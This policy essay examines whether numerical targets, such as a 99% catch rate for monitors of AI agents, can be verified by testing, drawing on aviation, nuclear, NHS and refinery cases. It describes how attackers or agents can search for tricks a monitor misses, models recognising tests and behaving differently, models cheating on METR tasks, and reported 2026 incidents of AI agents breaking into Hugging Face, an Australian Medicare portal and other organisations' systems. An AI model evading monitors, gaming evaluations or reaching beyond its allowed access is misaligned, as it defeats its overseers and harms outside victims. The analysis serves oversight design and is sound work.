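British nuclear guidelines from around 1991 were more modest, instructing engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible for some systems. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. Requirements have nevertheless become stricter since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) cite a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B twenty years before. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

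### What breaks the formula for AI

The 3/p rule works if the drills are like a random sample of real cases and the system stays the same. Attackers break the first condition because they choose their cases. By the same formula, if a monitor misses one trick in a hundred, someone who tries 299 different tricks has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that trick, so the relevant miss rate is close to 100%. An AI agent trying to get around its restrictions can search in the same way.

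In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticized the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and raised a related problem with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model. Red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, and real attackers may have more of both. For attackers, a regulator might do better to measure how many hours of skilled work it takes to get past the monitor, though that number has no simple relation to a 99% catch rate.

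Even without an attacker, drills are seldom independent. Suppose testers invent 30 tricks and reword each one ten times, and the monitor catches either all the wordings of a trick or none. The 300 drills then count as only 30 independent tests, and catching all 30 tricks establishes a catch rate of only about 90%.

Real use also has a different mix of cases from the drills. Suppose half the drills involve files, where the monitor misses 0.1% of forbidden actions, and half involve network commands, where it misses 1.9%. It misses 1% overall, so the developer meets its target. If customers use the agents mainly for network administration, so that nine in ten lapses involve network commands, the same monitor misses 1.7% of all lapses. The developer may not know the new mix, since it can count only the lapses that somebody noticed.

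Ziosi and colleagues describe other reasons why a model may perform differently in tests than in use. Evaluators may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its users will later have, which makes it look less capable than it is. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the results. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

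The last condition is that the system stays the same. According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability figure holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same use, and any change restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the old data. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to one module does not affect the others. That is much harder for a retrained model, because training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A developer that updates its agents every week can probably run 299 new drills each time, but three million would be much harder.

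### When the measuring instrument is wrong

Running more drills reduces sampling error but does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Three results from 2026 show how large this second kind of error can be. They concern what models can do rather than how well monitors catch them, but a test of a monitor also needs tasks, software to run them and a scoring rule.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The lowest figure counts those runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a rule required stronger safeguards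 at a time horizon of 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached that threshold would depend on a scoring decision that most drafters would not think to specify.

The scoring can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems with automatic checks of the answers. In February OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. These errors affect scores in opposite directions, but nobody could assume that they cancelled out. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found problems there. Developers and researchers had relied on SWE-bench Verified for a long time before the audit, so wide use is poor evidence that a test is sound.

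A model's score on a test can depend on its harness, the software that gives it the task and manages what it can remember. On the day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games that people can solve without instructions. Both scores may be right. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models because it comes from a harness that is the same for every company. The harness behind the higher score uses memory features that OpenAI designed. If customers can get the same features, a regulator worried about what they can do with the model should care more about the higher score. A requirement of "no more than 80% on ARC-AGI-3" would be incomplete without specifying the harness, because Astra would meet it with one and fail it with the other.

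Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this in 2011. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate enormous numbers of tests, they wrote, so the weak point had moved to the test harness and to the "oracle", whatever decides if each result is correct. The effect is easy to calculate. If the oracle overlooks a fraction m of the monitor's real misses, then n drills with no recorded miss show only that the miss rate is below about

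3 / (n × (1 − m)).

If the oracle overlooks half of the monitor's misses, a developer needs twice as many drills, which could be manageable. But the oracle for an AI monitor is often another AI model, which may have the same blind spots. If a trick fools both the monitor and the oracle, the oracle overlooks every resulting miss (m = 1), and no number of drills will reveal the problem.

### How far better testing can go

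Supporters of numerical targets have good replies to some of these objections. The simplest is that AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers could. If a drill takes a minute, three million drills would take almost six years run one after another, but about two days split across 1,000 computers. Reading the results at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so the oracle has to be automatic for most of them.

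Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can handle it quickly. They calculated that if a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets aviation's level. They doubted that this would help much with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. The mechanism that stops an AI agent fits the exception fairly well, because orders to stop should be rare, a trial takes about a minute, and testers can judge the result with a clock. This strengthens the earlier case for a numerical target for halting, since a regulator could set a very strict one and have some hope of verifying it.

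Another reply is to test the steps towards a disaster separately, as nuclear analysts do. Suppose a rule allows at most one task in ten million to end in an undetected, unstopped lapse. Testing this directly would take about 30 million tasks. The developer might instead show that agents leave their scope in fewer than one task in 1,000 (2,995 tests), that the monitor misses fewer than one lapse in 100 (299 tests), and that a second barrier, such as a lock on sensitive files, lets through fewer than one in 100 of the lapses the monitor misses (another 299). Multiplying these three limits gives one in ten million, and the whole process takes fewer than 3,600 tests. Confidence drops a little, because any of the three results could be a fluke, but it is still at least 85%.

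The multiplication is valid only if each step is tested on the cases that reach it. The lapses that get past the monitor are probably unusual, and the file lock may be worse at stopping unusual lapses. This is what happened with the 27 versions of the same program. To measure the lock's performance, testers would have to try it on lapses that the monitor had missed, and 299 drills might produce two of them. A red team could search for more, which is probably the best use of one, although the lapses it finds won't be a random sample.

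Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. For example, the monitor might give each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raise an alarm at 50 or above. If 3,000 drills with forbidden actions produce 300 scores below 90, 30 below 80 and three below 70, each step of ten points cuts the number by a factor of ten. If that pattern continues, one forbidden action in 100,000 will score below 50 and escape detection. Showing that rate directly would take 300,000 drills.

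An entirely new trick, however, might score 5 on its first appearance, without any earlier near misses. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation also applies, because a trend may not continue beyond the data. Still, developers can check the extrapolation more easily than NASA could. They can run 30,000 drills, then 300,000, and see at each stage whether the trend has continued. The method is reasonable for variations on known tricks but poor for entirely new ones.

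### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has collected yet. A developer could publish its monitor's expected miss rate before releasing an agent, and an independent assessor could then look for missed lapses in a random sample of real logs. The sample would have to be large. With the invented figures used earlier, agents lapse once in a thousand tasks and the monitor misses 1% of those lapses, so a million logs would contain about ten missed lapses. The assessor would need software to search the logs, and that software should work differently from the monitor. If the predictions held up over a dozen releases, critics would have to concede that drills can verify a target like 99% for ordinary lapses. If real miss rates were repeatedly several times higher than predicted, the 99% would describe little more than performance in drills.

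A cheaper experiment, which requires no release, is to have two teams independently write 1,000 drills each for the same monitor. If the monitor scores 99.2% on one set and 93% on the other, chance can't explain the gap, and the figure depends on who wrote the drills. A regulator should probably run this experiment before making any such number binding.

Neither experiment would measure how often a determined attacker will cause a catastrophe. If the limit on such catastrophes were one in a million or one in a billion, building a long enough record to check it would take far too long. The regulator would have to rely on arguments about design and on several different barriers, much as aviation and nuclear regulators do. For the 99% target, the regulator can at least write the test into the rule by allowing each new version of the agent no more than three misses in 773 drills.

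## What happens to a measure once developers must meet it?

Suppose a regulator adopts the limit of three misses in 773 drills, and a developer's monitor misses 20. The developer can build a better monitor. It can also train the monitor on the 20 drills it missed, argue that 17 of them were within the agent's scope after all, or move engineers from studying strange log entries to preparing for drills. All four would improve the result, but only building a better monitor is sure to make the agents safer.

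Critics of numerical targets often cite Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control, because people change their behaviour. This is a good reason to be suspicious of targets. But the three shortcuts work differently and need different remedies, and some targets have produced much of the improvement governments wanted.

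### Fitting the system to the test

American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment aboard.

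A developer can fit an AI monitor to a test without that much deceit. A monitor that flags every action catches 100% of the forbidden ones. A more plausible one might flag 5% of harmless tasks as a precaution. With the invented figures used earlier, ten million tasks a year and one lapse per thousand, that produces about 500,000 false alarms for 10,000 real lapses. The developer meets its 99% target, but only about one alarm in 50 is real, and its staff soon stop reading them.

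Retraining the monitor on drills it missed is harder to condemn. The engineers may sincerely think they are fixing faults, and they partly are, since some of what the monitor learns will carry over to similar tricks. But if the assessor reuses those drills, the new score mostly measures how well the monitor has learned them.

A model can also learn to recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even if nobody designed it to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and staged tasks tend to have recognisable features, such as invented company names or a forbidden option in plain view. If caution scores well in tasks with these features, the model may learn to be cautious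 when they are present rather than everywhere, and this can happen without the developer's knowledge.

Suppose an agent leaves its scope in 5% of tasks it doesn't recognise as tests and in none that it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 4.0%, an apparent improvement of almost a fifth with no change in real use. At 90% recognition, the measured rate would be 0.5%. But a model may recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would, so the rise to 20.6% doesn't show how wrong any score was.

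A monitor could meet the 99% target in drills but miss it in real use, because the agent and the monitor may both be AI models. An agent that recognises a drill may make no effort to hide its forbidden action, and a monitor that recognises one may look more carefully. Suppose the monitor misses 0.5% of forbidden actions in drills it recognises and 5% otherwise. If it recognises nine drills in ten, it misses 0.95% across all drills and meets the target, but it misses 5% in real use.

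### Changing how results are counted

In 2001 the English health department began publishing yearly ratings of zero to three stars for hospitals and other public health organisations. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results and gained more freedom for good ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the regime "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production targets.

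One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. After it became a key part of the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In honest records, the number of responses falls gradually past eight minutes, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified journeys of eight to nine minutes as taking eight minutes or less. Services also differed in the share of emergency calls they counted as life-threatening, from fewer than 10% to more than 50%.

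Some hospitals met a limit on how long patients waited on trolleys for a bed by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. That gap seems too wide to be explained by patients misremembering how long they waited.

A developer's results can be treated the same way. If an agent deletes a file that it had permission to edit, somebody has to decide whether the deletion was out of scope. A stopping time of 60 seconds also depends on whether the clock starts at the alarm or at the order to stop.

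OpenAI's best-known safety pledge shows how much leeway a developer can have even when its target is a simple percentage. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received what the company promised, according to people familiar with its work. According to a summary by Quartz, a business news site, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors, and the team's budget never came close to 20%.

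Proving a breach would still have been difficult. One of the sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. The base was also unclear in practice, because "secured to date" covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, and the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years (invented figures), the promised 20 units would be 2% of what it used. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%. That is far below 20%, but without the totals, outsiders cannot calculate how far it falls short of the promise as worded. OpenAI later said it was upholding the commitment, which it now described as covering safety work across the whole company.

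The refused requests suggest that OpenAI did not keep to the spirit of its pledge, however it is read. The pledge was voluntary and had no assessor, so it is weak evidence of what developers do under a binding rule. But a regulator who copied its wording into a rule would also have struggled to check compliance, because an accountant can check a resource target only after somebody has specified the total, the period, the recipients and the work that counts.

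### Moving effort to what the test measures

The eye department of a large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary committee's finding that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, a figure that is probably too low. The department could have met the target this way without falsifying anything, so an audit could have found its figures correct.

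*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants an employee to do two tasks but can measure only one. The employee cares about his pay and his total effort, but not about how that effort is divided. For a fixed wage, he will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks. If the employer starts paying for measured results, only time on the measured task earns him more, so he moves all his time to it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays only a fixed wage, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

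Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time but home renovation contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder who hurries can't do poor work unnoticed.

In an invented example, a safety team divides its week between preparing the monitor for drills and studying log entries that nobody can explain. The value of its work is the product of the hours spent on each task, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

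| Arrangement | Hours on drills | Hours on unexplained logs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salaries, even split | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus for every rise in the drill score | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Target that takes 30 hours to meet, same staff | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Same target, with ten more hours of staff time | 30 | 20 | 600 |

The team works longest under the bonus and gets the worst result. A target with a pass mark does less damage, because the team gains nothing by going further once it has passed. Whether the target helps depends on where the extra ten hours come from. The value falls by a quarter if they come out of the work on logs, but rises by half if the developer hires someone.

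The model has a formula for intermediate cases. With an accurate measure, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is

b₁ − k × b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose another hour on drills is worth 10 and another hour on logs is worth 16. If each hour on drills displaces half an hour on logs, the reward should be 10 − 8 = 2. If it displaces a whole hour, the reward should be negative, and the employer would do better to discourage work on drills. But k can also be below zero. If preparing for drills teaches the team to read logs faster, the two kinds of work support each other, and the case for a target is stronger than the value of the drills alone would suggest.

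### What happened to English waiting times

Theory can't determine whether a target will increase effort or only redirect it. The English health service offers unusually good evidence because Scotland had a similar service but did not adopt the same target regime. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares the two countries over the two years before the regime and the four years after it began. It subtracts the Scottish change in waiting times from the English one to remove any trend the countries shared. Relative to Scotland, the proportion of patients on English lists who had waited more than six months fell by about 20%. The fall was about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year.

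Scotland meanwhile appeared to meet its 12-month waiting target, but its published figures left out some patients, such as those who had turned down an admission date and those whose cases were of low clinical priority. In December 2002 these groups made up 28% of everyone waiting. Scotland would have missed its target under England's counting rules. Convenient counting evidently also occurs in regimes that do not threaten managers with dismissal.

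In a second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked directly for gaming. Relative to Scotland, waits in England fell by 13 days on average and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, though patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients relative to Scotland, without admitting fewer emergency patients or sending people home sooner. Overall deaths within 30 days of admission fell. But for each additional percentage point of patients who were about to exceed the waiting limit, temporary suspensions from the list rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%.

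These findings conflict less with Bevan and Hood's than the two sides' tone suggests. Hospitals treated more people faster, and some also adjusted their waiting lists. Bevan and Hood concede that they could not tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically. The studies by Propper and colleagues show that much of it was. But their main measure of harm is death, so it doesn't count a patient who goes blind after a cancelled appointment.

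The English results support targets backed by sanctions rather than targets alone. Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the threat to managers' jobs, and the ambulance target had achieved little before it counted towards the ratings.

The English record is also less encouraging for AI because shorter waits are something patients want. A hospital that really shortens them has done some good even if it neglects something else, but a monitor's score in drills benefits people outside the developer only as a sign of how the monitor will do in real use.

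### Remedies

False counting is the easiest of these problems to address. If a developer has altered 1% of its records, an assessor who compares 299 randomly chosen records with the raw logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record, by the same arithmetic as for drills. This check requires the developer to keep logs that it can't edit. Spot checks at 41 English hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood complain that such checks were rare, and that a government pleased with its figures has little reason to order more.

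That last problem remains even when the assessor runs the tests. The developer can no longer pick its best run or discard awkward drills, which helps a lot. But Soviet officials who supervised factories answered for the same output figures as the factory managers, and tolerated or even encouraged false reports. A regulator whose own success depends on how many developers pass would be in a similar position.

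Bevan and Hood recommend limiting fitting by telling people the procedure in advance and the details only afterwards. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera stands without knowing whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it. For AI, the regulator could publish the 99% figure and the definition of "out of scope", so that engineers know what to build towards, but keep the drills secret until the assessor has used them, and then publish and retire most of them. Replacing every drill would make it hard to compare one year's score with the next, so perhaps a fifth should stay secret and be reused the next year. Even those may leak, since the developer can record any drill that runs on its own computers.

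Keeping drills secret does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a new drill as a test by its style. Hiding drills among real tasks, replaying real incidents, and checking a sample of ordinary logs would help more. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far a model may recognise tests would also help, if the company can detect recognition that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

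Using several measures helps when each one blocks a particular shortcut. For example, a limit on false alarms stops a developer from meeting the 99% target with a monitor that flags everything. Adding measures to broaden coverage has worked less well. The English star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

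Moving effort is the hardest of the three to prevent, because every list of measures leaves something out. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that some people do only tasks the employer can measure and others do only the rest, and giving strong incentives only to the first group. They also point out that restrictions can replace incentives. A regulator could require a developer to keep a certain number of investigators who never prepare for drills. It would then have to define "investigator", which raises the same difficulties as OpenAI's 20%.

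Unannounced visits may do more. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors seldom finish a visit without a useful tip from staff. Similarly, an engineer whose manager has moved her off investigating strange log entries could tell an assessor what the drill score leaves out. But an assessor who acts on what she says is using judgement, which is a step towards a capacity standard.

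### Telling improvement from gaming

A regulator could find out which effect dominates by keeping a second measure that carries no penalty. For Propper and colleagues, that measure was hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check waiting-time targets. These showed much the same fall in long waits as the official lists, which is strong evidence that the fall was real.

For AI agents, the second measure could come from the random sample of real logs proposed in the previous section, if the assessor began collecting it a year before the target takes effect. Suppose the required drill score then rises from 95% to 99%. If the share caught in ordinary logs rises from 93% to 97%, the target has worked. If it stays at 93%, developers have improved only at the drills. The assessor could also record how long unexplained log entries wait for an investigator. If that wait grows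 as the drill score rises, it would suggest that the developer raised the score by diverting staff time from other work.

Monitors would probably improve somewhat without any target, so the regulator also needs a comparison group that doesn't face the target, like Scotland. It could draw lots to decide which half of the developers face the target in the first year. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, only a large difference between the groups could be distinguished from chance.

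## Which safety capacities do numerical targets miss?

A number can mislead even when nobody games it. In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City told the head of the company's refining business that the site had its best injury rate ever. Eight months later, an explosion there killed 15 people. Executives had taken the injury figures as evidence that the refinery was controlling its flammable liquids. The figures may well have been correct, but they mostly reflected falls and other everyday accidents.

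Supporters of capacity standards expect the same mistake with AI agents, because a monitor's score in drills measures only one ability. The table lists eight abilities a developer needs and the measure people usually offer as a substitute for each.

| Capacity | What it lets a developer do | Usual stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing unlisted hazards | Recognise a danger that is on nobody's checklist | Number of hazards found |
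| Detecting and attributing | Learn that something happened, and whose system did it | Time from incident to alert |
| Halting | Stop every system involved before the damage spreads | Seconds from order to stop |
| Authority to stop | Let safety staff halt a project that the company wants | A written policy, or a count of its uses |
| Reporting bad news | Get a warning from the people who see a problem to the people who can act | Number of reports |
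| Telling those affected | Let outsiders protect themselves | Hours until notification |
| Learning from near misses | Remove the cause before it does harm | Share of follow-up actions completed |
| Keeping expertise | Have people who understand the systems when something odd happens | Headcount, budget or staff turnover |

### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded near trailers where contractors were working. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) blamed failings at every level of the company.

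The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. The official US rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted a death as one injury. A release of flammable vapour that didn't ignite didn't raise either rate. The same stack had had eight earlier serious releases of flammable material. Three of them were missing from every BP database, and the refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

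BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had fallen. The workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paying less attention to rare catastrophes. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if it chose which developers to inspect based on how often their agents make minor errors, such as opening the wrong folder.

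### Davis-Besse and the reactor oversight process

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of its reactor. Staff were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid when it tipped, so they examined the steel around it. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining still held the coolant in, and engineers hadn't designed it to hold the reactor's pressure.

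Since 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated American nuclear plants under its reactor oversight process. Each plant reports numerical indicators, such as how often its reactor shuts down unexpectedly and how its coolant leakage compares with the limit in its licence. The NRC gives each indicator a colour, from green (best) through white and yellow to red, and inspectors' findings get colours on the same scale. Together, the colours determine how much extra inspection a plant receives.

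That indicator could not have warned of the hole. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had shown that boric acid from a leaking nozzle could corrode steel at around four inches a year, even when the leak was far below the permitted limit and too small for existing systems to measure directly. At that rate, the acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, and the indicator could have stayed green until the lining burst.

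Davis-Besse is also an awkward example for supporters of capacity standards, because expert judgement failed there too. The NRC and the industry had considered this hazard in 1993 and thought such corrosion unlikely, because they expected staff to find a leak before it did much damage. But the NRC did not independently check how well plants carried out the inspections meant to find such leaks. Some NRC staff knew about the corrosion tests, but the results never became widely known within the agency. The task force concluded that the NRC had failed to use information it already had when it assessed the plant's safety.

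The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The operator's restart plan addressed equipment and also included an independent evaluation of the plant's safety culture, roughly the habits and attitudes that affect how staff deal with danger. Consultants completed the evaluation in 2003 (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). The NRC later reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant and was satisfied only in 2009 that the operator had dealt with its organisational problems. That the process took seven years suggests that an annual visit may not be enough to grade an AI developer's culture.

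### Noticing and detecting

At Davis-Besse, someone thought a tipping nozzle was odd enough to investigate. A count of hazards found would be a poor measure of this ability to notice what needs investigating. A developer that lists 40 new hazards may be more alert than one that lists ten, or it may just have more hazards.

Anthropic missed an unlisted hazard in 2026. The company and a testing partner, Irregular, wrongly believed that certain tests of hacking ability had no internet access, and told the models so. In incidents going back to April, models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and published its findings on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that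 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in the break-ins. The models therefore stayed out of other people's systems in 99.996% of the runs. A developer with that record could meet a very strict numerical target without knowing that its agents had attacked anyone.

An assessor could get better evidence by planting something odd, such as connecting a supposedly offline test machine to a harmless dummy network, and seeing whether anyone asks why it has a connection. She could also read the notes on unexplained details that staff pursued without being asked, including those that came to nothing, because staff who investigate only real dangers are probably ignoring a few others.

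An organization can detect an incident without knowing who caused it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack but did not know who was responsible when it announced the incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

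How long did OpenAI take? OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to support several answers.

| If the clock starts at | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|
| 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through an internal service without permission | 55 |
| 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the network | 23 |
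| 5 July, when another alert led staff to find that agents had taken over the service | 15 |
| 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began | 9 |
| 19 July, when the alert came that led to the discovery | 1 |

OpenAI could fairly object to the earliest starting dates, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. But a developer that chose its own starting date could report any duration from a day to almost eight weeks.

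The most instructive alert came on 27 June, a day after agents had compromised the service. The monitoring did well on time to alert, and the alert would also count as a success under the 99% target, which covers only flagging. But the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

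To test attribution, an assessor could send a developer reports like those a victim would write and ask whether the developer's agents were responsible. Some of the reports should describe attacks by somebody else, because otherwise the developer could score perfectly by always answering yes.

### Halting every system involved

Halting is the safety capacity best suited to a numerical target, but the usual measure depends on staff already knowing what to stop. OpenAI shut down the active evaluations soon after it investigated the 19 July alert. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It then found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after it had traced the attack to itself. OpenAI's later 35-second limit would not include the time spent searching for that version.

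This omission is fairly easy to fix. An assessor could have several teams start agents of the same kind, order the developer to stop them all, and check whether any are still running. The measured time would end when the last agent stops.

Stopping an AI system quickly also does little good if the order to stop comes after the damage is done. In response to the 2026 incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for real-time oversight and clear response plans, and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

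### Authority and bad news

A safety team may be able to stop an agent in seconds but lack permission to stop the project that depends on it. The usual evidence that a team has this authority is a written policy, sometimes with a count of how often staff have used it. A count of zero could mean that nothing dangerous came up or that nobody dared to object. At Texas City, staff said dangerous conditions persisted after they had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". The site's leader argued that a 25% budget cut for 2005 was too deep, and got less than half of it restored.

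Even a regulator with clear legal powers can hesitate. In 2001 the NRC recommended that plants like Davis-Besse inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC began to prepare an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February in return for extra precautions. Staff found the hole during the shutdown that followed.

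OpenAI has since promised to clarify "decision rights" when agents misbehave, including who may pause work and who may approve a restart. Presumably these rights were not clear enough in June. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble, which is good evidence that somebody there could stop evaluations, but stopping a product launch would mean giving up much more.

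To judge how much authority safety staff have, an assessor should ask about the last few times they objected to something valuable, including who made the decision, how long it took, and what had happened to the objector's career a year later. She should also put these questions to the objectors without their managers in the room.

The number of problems reported is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many problems occur and what share of them people report. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses one year and 80 the next, while the share that staff report rises from 30% to 60%. Reports would rise from 30 to 48, so the developer's figures would look 60% worse even though it had become safer and more honest. A rule that penalised the developer for this increase would discourage staff from reporting problems.

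At Texas City, a safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The control computers had recorded some of what staff left out. In more than three-quarters of startups during the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range, but operators did not report this and managers did not review the records. Comparing machine records with staff reports gives much better evidence of underreporting than counting reports alone. An AI developer could make the same comparison using its logs.

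### Telling others and learning

OpenAI's handling of a break-in in Australia shows how little a notification deadline can guarantee. On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and the agency that runs the portal read the email a day and a half later.

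According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between the discovery of the breach and the notice "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the way the notice arrived. But some of the delay was the government's own. Officials first rated the breach low-impact, and his office did not hear of it until 19 September.

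Suppose a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery. OpenAI would have been almost four weeks late if discovery means 12 August, but might have complied if it means the end of validation. Anthropic identified its three break-ins on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July, so it would have met or missed the deadline by hours. When it published its account three days later, it had reached only two of the three. Neither had noticed the intrusion, which makes notification especially important, because a victim that doesn't know about a break-in won't know to change its passwords.

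Recipients are best placed to judge a notice, so an assessor could ask them whether it reached someone who could act and gave that person enough information to do so. A developer could also rehearse by sending a mock warning at a weekend to organisations that volunteer to receive one.

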